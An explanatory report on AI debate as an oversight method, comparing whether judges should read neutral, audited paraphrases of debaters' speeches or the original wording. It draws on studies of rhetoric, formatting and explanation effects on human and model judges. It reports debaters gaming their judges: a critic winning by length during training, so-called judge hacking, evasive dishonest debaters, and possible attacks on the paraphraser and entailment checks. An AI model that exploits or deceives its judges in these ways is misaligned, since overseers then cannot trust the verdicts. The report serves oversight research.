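# Whether auditing paraphrases works better than showing AI debate judges the original text

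## Four ways to present a debate to its judge

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors could not answer unaided. Two AI models, the debaters, argue over the answer to a question. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads their arguments and decides which answer is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game, in which one debater's gain is the other's loss. Both debaters see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then the judge picks a winner.

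The proposal depends on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one that survives. Suppose two debaters are asked where to go on holiday, and one answers Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater points out that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge needs no prior knowledge of passports and only has to assess the last point in dispute. Irving and colleagues also gave a theoretical version, in which a judge limited to quick computations can settle the problems in the class NP by checking one proposed answer. By watching two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most theorists believe is much larger.

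Their first experiment used no language because the language models of the time were not good enough, according to OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a summary for general readers. The judge was a small classifier that guessed a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and each had to name its digit in advance, the judge was right 88.9% of the time. Debaters in that game can pick misleading pixels but cannot fake them, and pixels, unlike speeches, have no tone of voice.

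### Why style can pay

Debate can be used to train models as well as to get answers, and in training the judge's decision becomes the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one model play both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic who attacks the solution. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, and training reinforced whatever had won votes. The reward depends on the truth only through the judge's votes, so the critic gains as much from a vote won by sounding thorough as from one won by finding an error.

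In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, which had no length limit, the critiques grew longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for longer text. They think debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge by default unless something restrains the players, so they limited each critique to at most 150 words. With this limit, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% for training without a critic, and stayed near its peak for much longer. But they also note that the limit stops a critic from making some points with enough nuance. Any filter on style carries the same risk of removing some of the argument along with the padding.

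Rhetoric can sway human judges too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), rhetorical devices moved human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) calls it "judge hacking" when AI systems learn to exploit their judges' biases. Other tactics depend little on style. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues), an account of work at OpenAI in late 2019, describes free-text debates between people in which dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered the story away from their weak points. A plainer rewriting would leave much of this intact, because rewording an evasive reply doesn't make it answer the question.

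How much this matters depends on how the verdicts are used. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to use) based on debate training. One of its key assumptions is that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough. If debaters win verdicts through style, that assumption is weaker, and further training makes the problem worse.

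### One speech, four arrangements

One response is to put a third model between the debaters and the judge. This trusted model, which its operators have reason to think is not trying to influence the verdict, rewrites each speech as a neutral paraphrase in plain, uniform prose that keeps the argument and drops the rhetoric. The paraphrase can introduce distortion, which is a change to a claim's content or degree of certainty.

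- Audited paraphrase: the judge reads only neutral paraphrases, and only those that have passed a fidelity audit, a set of checks for distortion.
- Both versions: the judge reads each original speech together with its paraphrase.
- Paraphrase on request: the judge reads the originals, and the trusted model rewrites a speech only when someone asks.
- Original only: the judge reads the debaters' own words and nobody rewrites anything.

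Take an invented debate about whether a new bus lane shortened the journey to a hospital. The debater arguing for "yes" writes:

> Ask the nurses who stood in the rain while one full bus after another crawled past. The new lane may have cut the trip to the hospital by four minutes, and my opponent's only answer is a sulk about roadworks that ended in March.

The trusted model turns this into:

> The new lane cut the trip to the hospital by four minutes. The opponent's counter-argument concerns roadworks that ended in March.

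The paraphrase removes the nurses and the sulk, as intended, but it also drops "may have" and so states a possibility as fact. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studies this kind of change in language models' rewrites of science news and radiology reports.

Under audited paraphrase, the fairness of what the judge reads depends on the audit. If the audit catches the missing hedge, the trusted model tries again and the judge reads a fair, plain version of the speech. If it doesn't, the judge reads a confident claim that the debater never made and can't find out. Under original only, the judge sees the hedge, but also the wet nurses and the insult to the other side.

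The other two arrangements fall roughly in between. A judge who sees both versions can notice the change from "may have cut" to "cut" if the judge compares them line by line. That judge has also read the rhetoric, so the paraphrase can only correct an impression already made. With paraphrase on request, the judge also reads the rhetoric first, and if nobody asks for a paraphrase, the judge sees only the original. A requested paraphrase loses the hedge, but the judge can still check it against the original, and the error affects only that speech.

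### What the audit checks

A fidelity audit has three layers: entailment checks, debater objections and spot checks.

Entailment is looser than logical proof. *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis, 2009) says that one text entails another if a person who reads and trusts the first would most likely infer that the second is also true. It defines a paraphrase as entailment in both directions. A small classifier or a language model can therefore check whether a debate speech entails its paraphrase, to show that the trusted model added nothing, and whether the paraphrase entails the speech's claims, to show that none were lost.

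The bus speech shows why both tests are necessary. Its paraphrase drops a hedge, changing "the lane may have cut the trip" to "the lane cut the trip". The paraphrase passes the nothing-lost test because it entails the original. It fails the nothing-added test, as it should, because the original does not entail it. In terms of entailment, dropping the hedge is an addition, so an audit that only checked whether every claim in the original had survived would have passed this paraphrase.

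The nothing-lost test is also hard to apply, because somebody has to decide what counts as a claim in the original. The nurses watching full buses crawl past could be descriptive detail, or could be weak evidence that the old service was slow. If it is evidence, the paraphrase has lost a claim. If the test covered every phrase in the original, almost any successful paraphrase would fail it.

An audit that required a paraphrase and its original to entail each other would reject many paraphrases that people consider good, even with ordinary sentences. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022), a thesis, had people label the same sentence pairs for both paraphrase and entailment. Of the pairs they accepted as paraphrases, 64% showed entailment in both directions, 28% in one direction only, and 8% in neither. In practice, designers set thresholds. *ALEE*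 (2026), a benchmark that needs pairs of sentences with different meanings, runs an entailment model in both directions between a sentence and its altered copy. It discards the copy if both directions are classed as entailment or if either scores above 0.8. A fidelity audit would run the same check but keep roughly what *ALEE* discards, and it would have to choose its own threshold to balance false alarms against misses.

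A debater objection is a debater's complaint that the paraphrase misstates its speech. The rules that Barnes and colleagues arrived at include something similar. Each debater may object to any claim in the opponent's argument, and a contested objection can become the subject of the next round. In the audit, the debater objects to the trusted model's work instead. The bus speech shows a gap in this check. Losing the hedge makes the speaker's case stronger, so the speaker has no reason to object. The opponent does have a reason, but a debater can object only to the paraphrase of its own speech.

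Spot checks, in which people closely read a sample, can find errors that an automatic test doesn't check for. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) describes a system that translates reasoning steps into formal logic and uses a solver called Z3 to test whether each step follows from its stated support. When people inspected 50 steps that had passed, 46 translations were faithful, three were stronger than the original claims, and one changed the meaning. Z3 compares the formal statements only with one another, so it can miss translation errors. The sample is small and formal logic is very different from plain English, but three of the four errors strengthened the original claim, as the missing "may have" did.

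An auditor that catches planted errors may still be a poor guide to how many subtle ones there are. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), a study of how AI systems decide consumer complaints, used two language models to audit rewritten complaints. In a test on texts with deliberately altered facts, the models flagged 99% and 98% of them. But on ordinary rewrites in various social styles, one flagged a material change in 3.3% of cases and the other in 11.7%, and their agreement was only slightly better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

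### A debate of 90 claims, and a rule for accuracy

The calculations assume a debate with two debaters and three rounds, which makes six speeches. Each speech contains 15 claims, for a total of 90. Six speeches is a realistic number, since Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns and Liu and colleagues also used six speeches. The speeches here are longer than the 100 words per turn that Carro and colleagues allowed, because 15 claims would hardly fit in 100 words. Checking every claim in both directions takes 180 entailment tests per debate.

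With so many claims, small error rates add up. If 1% of claims are distorted without being caught, the expected number per debate is 0.9, and about 60% of debates contain at least one (assuming the errors are independent). Most of these errors will not matter. The verdict in the bus debate might depend on the four minutes or on something else.

Whether audited paraphrase gives more accurate verdicts than original only depends on five quantities:

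- r, the chance that rhetoric causes a wrong verdict when the judge reads the originals
- s, the share of that effect which the paraphrase removes
- m, the expected number of uncaught distortions in a debate
- h, the chance that one such distortion spoils a verdict that would have been right
- a, the added errors from attacks on the new components, such as speeches written to mislead the trusted model or the entailment check

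Under original only, rhetoric costs r. Under audited paraphrase, the part of the rhetoric that survives costs (1 − s)·r, the distortions cost m·h, and the attacks cost a. Errors that would happen either way cancel out. Audited paraphrase therefore wins only when

s·r > m·h + a

This approximation works only for small probabilities, because it adds the chances as if failures never coincided. With m = 1.5 and h = 0.02, the product is 3%, and the exact figure for independent distortions is nearly the same. With m = 10 and h = 0.1, the product is 100% but the exact figure is about 65%, so the approximation is too inaccurate to be much use.

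An example with invented values shows how tight the margin can be. Suppose rhetoric causes a wrong verdict in 8% of debates, the paraphrase removes half of that, attacks add one percentage point of error, and each uncaught distortion has a 2% chance of spoiling the verdict. Before counting distortions, the net gain is 3 points, so audited paraphrase breaks even at 1.5 uncaught distortions per debate, or one in 60 claims. If the trusted model distorts 5% of the claims and the audit catches 70% of those, 1.35 distortions remain per debate and audited paraphrase comes out slightly ahead. If the paraphrase removes only a quarter of the effect of rhetoric, the break-even point drops to half a distortion per debate, or one in 180 claims, and the same audit misses far too many.

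The same quantities describe the arrangements in between. Giving the judge both versions probably lowers s, because the judge still sees the rhetoric, and lowers h, because the judge can check the original wording. Rewriting one speech in six, on request, cuts m to about a sixth of its value and also lowers s.

None of the five values is fixed. Training a debater against a judge who reads originals will make it better at rhetoric, as happened with the critic in the runs without a word limit, and r will rise. If a debater instead trains against a trusted model and an entailment check, it will look for weaknesses in them, and a will rise. Values measured on debaters without such training are therefore probably too low on both sides of the inequality.

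### No direct comparison exists

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment in which judges decide the same debates under two or more of the four arrangements. Carro and colleagues instead varied the type and number of judges, and Kenton and colleagues varied the number of turns and the word limit. Liu and colleagues changed the wording of arguments and suggest giving judges checklists and explicit criteria, but they did not test a rewriting.

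The closest evidence comes from the complaints study. Priest took 500 complaints to US financial firms, each in 36 versions that imitated writers of different age, education, income and region, and had AI systems decide on a remedy. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote all 18,000 texts in one plain, polite style, and the systems decided again. Remedies were scored on a scale from no action to a payment. In GPT-4o-mini's decisions, the advantage of college-educated over high-school style shrank by 94%, and that of high-income over low-income style by 87%. Its response to real differences in the facts hardly changed. Two outside models audited 150 of the plain rewrites. At least one of them flagged a material change of fact in 6.5%, and both did in 0.2%.

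This result calls for caution, despite an s close to 0.9 and few distortions. The original gaps were tiny, with styles differing by less than one percentage point in how often a complainant got money, so the rewriting removed a large share of a small difference. On that more concrete measure, the income gap only halved, from 0.80 to 0.42 points. With the same plain texts, a different decision system, Jev, reversed two of its gaps, which then favoured younger and less educated styles at nearly the original size. The rewriting also did not clearly make decisions on the same complaint more consistent. Priest suggests that a standardising rewrite is itself a paraphrase, with accidents of wording that can tip a decision. Complaints also have no opponent to answer them, no known right verdict, and no author trained to win.

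An alternative to rewriting is to keep the original text and add warnings about its style or tactics. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, trained a module that describes a research proposal's styling to a model judge and warns against rewarding it. The warnings raised the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred a plain, strong idea to a weak one with persuasive packaging from 55% to 90%. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that points out manipulative tactics to people during a conversation with an AI agent. People who saw these disclosures moved 3.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the agent was pushing, compared with 15.3 points for people who did not. Neither experiment involved two opposing debaters, but neither method adds a risk of distortion, because the judge or reader still has the original words.

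Rewriting can also fail because style was not the problem. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student mathematics answers that a model judge had graded badly and rewrote them in a standard format, preserving the reasoning. The judge still graded 88.9% of them badly. It had trouble following how students reason, an error that falls outside r and that neutral prose does not fix.

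## Detective-story debates judged by people who read the original wording

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether wording can sway people who judge AI debates. Their judges read only the debaters' original words, so the results give a rough idea of how much harm a neutral paraphrase would need to undo.

The debates used four short detective stories with known culprits, and paired each culprit with an innocent suspect whom readers of a mystery website had also suspected. In one story, a diamond necklace vanishes from a bed during a dinner party. One model accused Fiona Duncan, a quiet guest in pointed heels, and another accused Colonel Barrow, who is clumsy and has enormous pockets. Each model recounted the facts, argued its case, and then rebutted the other side. Both had to stick to the facts of the story, but the judges never saw the story itself.

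Each story had one plain debate and 16 altered copies, for a total of 68 debates. In each altered copy, one side's argument and rebuttal used one of four manipulations: anchoring, logical fallacies, jargon or verbosity. The side using the manipulation accused the real culprit in half the copies and the rival suspect in the other half. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and could earn a 50-cent bonus for picking the right side.

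### An average shift of 8.6 points

When the first speaker used a manipulation, 66.9% of judges sided with the first speaker. When the second speaker used one, 49.7% did. Moving the manipulation from one side to the other takes an advantage from one debater and gives it to the opponent, so the effect of a single manipulation is half the gap, or 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The formal version is a logistic regression,

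logit P(judge picks the first speaker) = α + βX

where X is +1 if the first speaker uses the manipulation, −1 if the second does, and 0 in a plain debate. The fitted values, α = 0.448 and β = 0.366, give probabilities of 69.3% and 52.0%, and half the difference is again 8.6 points.

The plain debates don't fit this pattern well. In them, 70.8% of judges picked the first speaker, slightly more than when that speaker was using a manipulation. If these figures are accurate, rhetoric did nothing for first speakers and gained second speakers 21 points. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so the 70.8% could easily be off by ten points, but the 8.6 figure is still an average over first and second speakers, for whom the effect may be quite different.

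The experiment also selected for effective rhetoric. Six language models judged every altered debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model switched towards the manipulated side and none switched away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore describe only manipulations that had already swayed at least one model. Training would also select for effective rhetoric, so the figure is more relevant to trained debaters than to untrained ones.

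The opponent's speeches stayed the same in every copy. An opponent whose position had been caricatured could not point this out, because its rebuttal responded to what the other side planned to say, not to the words it used. In a live debate, an opponent would probably catch some of these tricks.

### What a faithful paraphrase could remove

The separate estimates for the four manipulations are close together, and none is statistically significant alone.

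| Manipulation | What the debater did | Shift in points (95% interval) | Could a faithful paraphrase remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | Put ordinary facts in legal or technical terms | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) | Mostly |
| Verbosity | Added a second reason with its own facts | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) | No |
| Fallacies | Used one of seven kinds of bad inference | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) | No, but plain wording may expose some |
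| Anchoring | Opened with one reason and kept returning to it | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) | Only by cutting or reordering |

The case for rewriting is strongest when the original uses jargon. A sample sentence in the debaters' instructions describes a witness's mistake about a time as a "localized temporal inconsistency". A trusted model can rewrite this as "the witness got one time wrong" without losing any meaning.

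Removing jargon should also hurt bad arguments more than good ones. Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. One circular explanation said crushed candy gives off light because crushing candy can result in visible light. Adding phrases like "charged leptons collide" to circular explanations raised average satisfaction from about 2.8 to 3.5. Complete explanations scored about 4.4 without jargon, and adding it made no clear difference. Even invented terms made circular explanations more satisfying. Readers apparently noticed the gap in a plain circular explanation but assumed the jargon filled it. However, the participants rated single explanations, with no opponent to point out the gap.

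The verbose debaters in this experiment gave an additional reason for their accusation, with supporting facts and an explanation, rather than padding that a paraphrase could cut. A paraphrase that left this reason out would rightly fail the nothing-lost test. A judge who finds two reasons more convincing than one may not be making a mistake. The verbosity estimate, the largest of the four, therefore concerns content that a faithful paraphrase has to keep.

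There is better evidence that the amount of content persuades people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people, some of them champion debaters, tried to change strangers' views on British policy by text chat. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too. The AI systems used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for such markers of conviction did not reduce the AI systems' advantage.

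A faithful paraphrase would keep every one of those claims, including the false ones. Limiting length could do more. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its 4.1-point lead over coached debaters disappeared. However, nobody argued the other side in these chats. A length limit also cuts good arguments, but unlike paraphrasing, it doesn't risk misquoting anyone.

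Fallacies are even harder for a paraphrase to handle, because they are part of the argument itself. Suppose a debater says that the defendant once lost his temper with a coworker, and that this outburst reveals what he was capable of on the night of the crime. Even in plain prose, this draws a broad conclusion from a single incident. The trusted model would improve the debater's reasoning if it softened "reveals" to "may suggest", and would decide part of the case if it deleted the inference. A paraphrase of a straw man has to repeat the false account of what the opponent said, so an audit that compares the paraphrase with the speaker's own speech will pass it.

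Plain wording might still help the judge spot some fallacies. Begging the question, where the premise assumes the conclusion, is close to the circular explanations that Cruz and Lombrozo tested, so it should look weaker without technical language. That benefit requires no change to the argument, but it depends on the judge noticing the fallacy.

Anchoring worked through the structure of the argument. The debater opened with a cue that emphasised one reason, then began its rebuttal by returning to it. A faithful paraphrase keeps a statement that one clue remains the strongest evidence, because that is a claim about the weight of the evidence. To weaken the anchor, the trusted model would have to drop the cue or move the favoured reason further down. That would change what the judge reads first, which goes well beyond rewording.

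None of the four manipulations was an appeal to emotion, such as the nurses in the rain in the bus-lane speech. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (Chen and Eger, 2025) comes closer to testing such appeals. Chen and Eger had GPT-4o rewrite English and German arguments to be either more or less emotional while keeping the meaning, and crowdworkers rated the similarity of content at 4.5 out of 5. Other people then compared the arguments, original or rewritten, with a second argument for the same position. Changing the emotion left their ranking unchanged in roughly 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset.

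When the ranking did change, the direction varied. In parliamentary debates, emotion helped an argument more often than it hurt, by about eight percentage points. In a set of German arguments on topics such as health and law, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%. Some of these changes may have occurred only because people do not always give the same answer twice. Removing emotion would therefore affect quite a few judgments, but it would not reliably weaken the side that used it.

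These results allow a crude guess at s, the share of rhetoric's effect that a paraphrase removes. If the four estimates are right and debaters use the four manipulations equally often, removing jargon would eliminate about a fifth of the total effect. A trusted model that also broke up the anchoring would eliminate nearly half, but it would have to depart further from the original speech. The intervals are far too wide to rely much on either number. With s at a fifth, r at 8.6%, and the same invented values as before for attacks and distortions, audited paraphrase breaks even at only about 0.4 uncaught distortions per debate, or fewer than one in 200 claims.

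### Rhetoric can win debates without lowering accuracy

Even that calculation is generous, because setting r at 8.6% assumes that only the debater with the wrong answer uses rhetoric. In the experiment, the debater with the right answer used it just as often. Rhetoric pushed some judges towards the culprit and others away, so average accuracy barely changed. Liu and colleagues' breakdowns add up to 153 correct verdicts out of 297 in the altered debates (51.5%) and 37 out of 72 in the plain ones (51.4%).

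So with these debaters, removing all rhetoric would probably have left accuracy about the same, and any uncaught distortions would then have lowered it. Wording was not the judges' main problem, since they did about as well as a coin toss when nobody was manipulating them.

Training is different because it rewards wins. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) measures win rate and judge accuracy separately. A debater's win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer, averaged over both assignments of sides so that an easier answer gives no advantage. Judge accuracy is the share of correct verdicts when two identical copies of a debater argue against each other. A new trick can raise win rate without changing judge accuracy, because both copies use it.

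In the detective debates, the manipulated side won 174 of 297 times, or 58.6%. If a win earns a reward of 1, using the manipulation raises the expected reward by about 0.086 per debate, whether the debater is accusing the culprit or the rival, so training would reinforce it. The opponent would learn it too, and the two advantages might cancel, but neither debater could then stop using it without losing more debates. Accuracy could look stable for a while as both debaters put more effort into rhetoric and less into evidence. Nobody has shown this with these manipulations. The debaters used them because they were told to, and the experiment involved no training.

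Kenton and colleagues did train their models, and the judge became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones as training went on. With a deliberately weakened judge, the decline was smaller when a critic attacked the solution, and smaller still when the solver could reply to the critic. Training against the weakened judge with this reply produced nearly the same accuracy as training against the normal judge without it. Another round of debate may therefore achieve part of what a paraphrase is meant to achieve, at least for model judges on mathematics problems.

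The effect on debaters' incentives is probably a stronger reason for paraphrasing than accuracy on today's debates. If the judge never sees jargon, debaters can't be rewarded for it. But extra claims, fallacies and anchoring would get through and still be rewarded, so training against a judge who reads only paraphrases would probably push debaters towards rhetoric that survives paraphrasing.

### Who speaks first

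Speaking order appeared to affect judges' accuracy more than any of the rhetoric did. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the plain debates, at 75% against 32%. Paraphrasing doesn't change the order of the speeches, so it would not reduce this effect.

The size of the effect is uncertain, however, because the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. Comparing speaking orders therefore also means comparing two pairs of stories, and the first pair may have produced easier debates. There are some signs that it did not. Among website readers who had the full text, each pair contained one story with an obvious culprit and one that divided opinion. And when the six language models judged the four plain debates, they picked the first speaker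 in only 9 of 24 verdicts, so the first speaker's case was not obviously stronger. A real order effect in people seems likely, but four stories are too few to measure it well.

Changing the format is the natural remedy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the two debaters present their arguments simultaneously in each round, so neither gets to reply first. A judge still has to read one text before the other. Showing each order to half the judges would deal with that and take almost no extra effort.

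### Noticing the rhetoric, and cheaper remedies

Only 88 of the 297 judges of altered debates (30%) correctly named the manipulated side afterwards. Those 88 had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, or they may have been readier to call a side biased because they had just rejected it, since they were asked after giving their verdict. Nearly half the judges of plain debates also reported bias where there was none.

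Spotting the manipulated side did not make judges more accurate either. Those who identified it were right 52% of the time, and the rest 51%. Rhetoric appeared on the correct side as often as on the wrong one, so judges who penalized it would lose as many correct verdicts as they gained. Self-reported experience did not help, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

Liu and colleagues suggest checklists, which researchers have proposed as a way to slow down judges in court. An AI debate judge might have to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before voting. Liu and colleagues have not tested this, but it would take far less work than rewriting every speech.

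They also suggest directing judges towards physical evidence. Judges who explained their verdict mainly by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Most of that difference comes from the necklace story, where the solution depends on marks left by Fiona's heels. In that story, 85% of the judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the others. In the story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest, and in the remaining two stories hardly anyone cited it. Relying on physical evidence also didn't protect judges from rhetoric, since those who did so sided with the manipulated debater 69% of the time.

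Some experimental evidence suggests that the effect of jargon, at least, can be reduced without rewriting the text. Cruz and Lombrozo asked people to explain a phenomenon themselves after reading a circular explanation of it. Their satisfaction with the jargon-filled versions fell by 0.42 points, and their satisfaction with the plain versions rose slightly. A debate judge could do something similar before voting by explaining in a few sentences how the evidence from the side they favor leads to its conclusion.

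## Model judges tested with persuasive wording and with rewritten text

In the detective debates, a single manipulation moved human verdicts by 8.6 points. But a language model would judge many AI debates, and it may react to wording quite differently from a person. Nobody seems to have had a model judge debates from neutral paraphrases. One large experiment did roughly the reverse, adding rhetoric to plain explanations and checking whether model judges became easier to mislead.

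Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, showed 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer. Each model rated the answer as definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct, and either "incorrect" label counted as a rejection. The questions concerned medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. Of the 180 proposed answers, 96 were wrong. For each item, only the explanation next to the answer changed.

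### Adding rhetoric to an explanation

| Explanation shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive rewrite of the trace | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Generic filler | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning about a different question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Even without an explanation, the judges caught fewer than half of the wrong answers. A plain justification lowered that share by 12.7 points, a reasoning trace (the step-by-step working a model writes before answering) by 13.8, and deliberate persuasion by 12.5.

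Cai and colleagues' persuasive explanations are the most relevant to paraphrasing because they add rhetoric, which a neutral paraphrase would remove. A model rewrote each reasoning trace with one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as threats, compliments or expert endorsement, under instructions to preserve the evidence. The judges accepted no more wrong answers after this rewriting, so they would probably accept about as many if a paraphrase removed the rhetoric.

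The amount of rhetoric didn't matter either. Three models rated the rhetoric in the explanations from 1 to 5, and across the 41 techniques the rank correlation between these ratings and the drop in rejections of wrong answers was 0.00. Threats, which had the highest average rating, reduced these rejections by 15.2 points, and an "information-dense" style, which had the lowest, reduced them by 14.4 points.

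The persuasive wording in these tests was fairly mild, however. Even threats averaged just under 3 out of 5, and the explanations were only 80 to 100 words long. One sample does little more than call its way of reading a chart "shared" and "common-sense". A debater trained for a long time against one judge might find wording with a much stronger effect, as Kenton and colleagues' critic did with length.

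The last two rows of the table suggest that the judges became more lenient only when the explanation gave specific support for the answer they were judging. Generic filler that could have accompanied any image made them slightly stricter, and reasoning about a different question made them much stricter. A faithful paraphrase has to keep that specific support, and an audit should reject one that loses it. For judges like these, s (the share of rhetoric's effect that a paraphrase removes) could therefore be close to zero, in which case no fidelity audit would make paraphrasing worthwhile.

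Even after calling a wrong answer definitely incorrect, judges accepted it 36% to 39% of the time when it came with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when it came with generic filler. Knowing the subject protected them only partly. On a separate set of 70 easy questions, the judges answered 93% correctly themselves, but persuasive explanations still reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

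Explanations misled the stronger judges less. The eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, lost about 20 points on wrong answers. Four of the six proprietary models lost between 4 and 13, and the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. It is unclear which group better resembles a debate judge. Debate is meant for judges weaker than the debaters, but a weak judge in late 2026 may be far more capable than an open model with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Cai and colleagues also ran the proprietary judges at their lowest reasoning settings.

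### A lower bar for both right and wrong answers

The explanations also made judges reject fewer right answers. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgments, separates how well a judge tells right from wrong from how readily it says yes. Let W be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and R the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½[z(W) + z(R)]

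where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A lower c means a lower bar for accepting an answer.

Calculated from the averages in the table, d′ is 0.54 and c is −0.46 without an explanation, compared with 0.61 and −0.84 with a plain justification. Cai and colleagues calculated the values for each judge and then averaged them, with similar results. They found that c fell by 0.39 to 0.45, depending on the type of explanation, while d′ rose by 0.04 to 0.09, too little to distinguish from no change. Overall accuracy fell only from 58.3% to about 56.5%, because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

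This makes the result less worrying for debates, where the judge chooses between two answers. If both come with plausible explanations, a lower bar helps both. In the usual version of the theory, a judge who compares one right and one wrong answer picks the right one with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the normal distribution function. This probability does not depend on the bar c. With the average values above, the judge would be right about 65% of the time without explanations and 67% with plain ones.

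The cancellation fails if one side is better at sounding plausible, because that side's answer then gets a bigger boost and training would reward whatever produced the boost. But the advantage would come from specific, coherent support for the answer, and Cai and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that changing the tone would remove it.

### Warning the judge, or asking for a summary

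Cai and colleagues also tried adding one sentence to the judge's instructions. They tested five such sentences on ten of the judges, using persuasive explanations.

| What the judge received | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| Explanation, no extra instruction | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| "Be conservative" about accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% |
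| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |
| Warning that the explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% |
| Warning that the explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% |

The call for caution worked best, but it recovered only 6 of the 16 points lost, and two small Gemma models account for about three quarters of that gain. It also led judges to reject more right answers. It would probably help less in a debate, where the judge can't reject both sides. The two general warnings had almost no effect. Ji and colleagues' warnings, which described the styling of the specific proposal being judged, had a much larger effect in their experiment.

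Asking the judge for a summary comes closest to a paraphrase, but it didn't help on average. Results varied widely between models. Rejections rose from 30.8% to 41.7% for Gemini 3 Flash and roughly doubled for Qwen3-VL-8B, but fell from 25.8% to 15.8% for Gemma 3 12B. This is also a weak test of paraphrasing, because the judge still had the original explanation. It may never have written a summary, since the same prompt told it to output only the letter of its verdict.

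Changing the layout had a clearer effect. In most of the experiment, the judges saw the answer and the explanation in separate fields. When Cai and colleagues merged them into one response for six open-weight judges, the explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 when the fields were separate. A debate could easily keep each debater's answer separate from its argument, without rewording either.

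### Formatting, which a script can remove

Formatting can have an even larger effect. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) took answers to 50 questions and compared a version in markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type, with a plain prose version of the same content. Five model judges chose between the versions, and two people did the same for 30 of the pairs.

On those 30 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the markdown version 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 3.3 73% and GPT-4o 53%. The people chose it 57% of the time, but that figure is shaky because one of the two was Soumik, they agreed on only about half the pairs, and the margin of error is about 13 points. An error that large could account for most of the 16-point gap between Llama and the people, but less than half of the gap for either Gemini model.

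Some of this preference may be reasonable, because headings and lists help with technical material. Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for mathematics and factual questions, but showed no preference in creative writing. In a debate, both sides answer the same question, so formatting would matter only if one side used more of it, and trained debaters would probably both learn to use it.

Soumik recommends either making the format uniform before judging or telling the judge to ignore formatting. A short script can delete the asterisks, hash signs and bullet marks without changing any words. It can't turn "may have cut" into "cut", so it needs no fidelity audit. The script would have to handle exceptions such as asterisks that mean multiplication and tables whose columns would run together. Requiring debaters to write in plain paragraphs would avoid most of those problems. It would also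 avoid the choppy fragments left when a script strips a bulleted list, since Soumik's judges never had to read such fragments.

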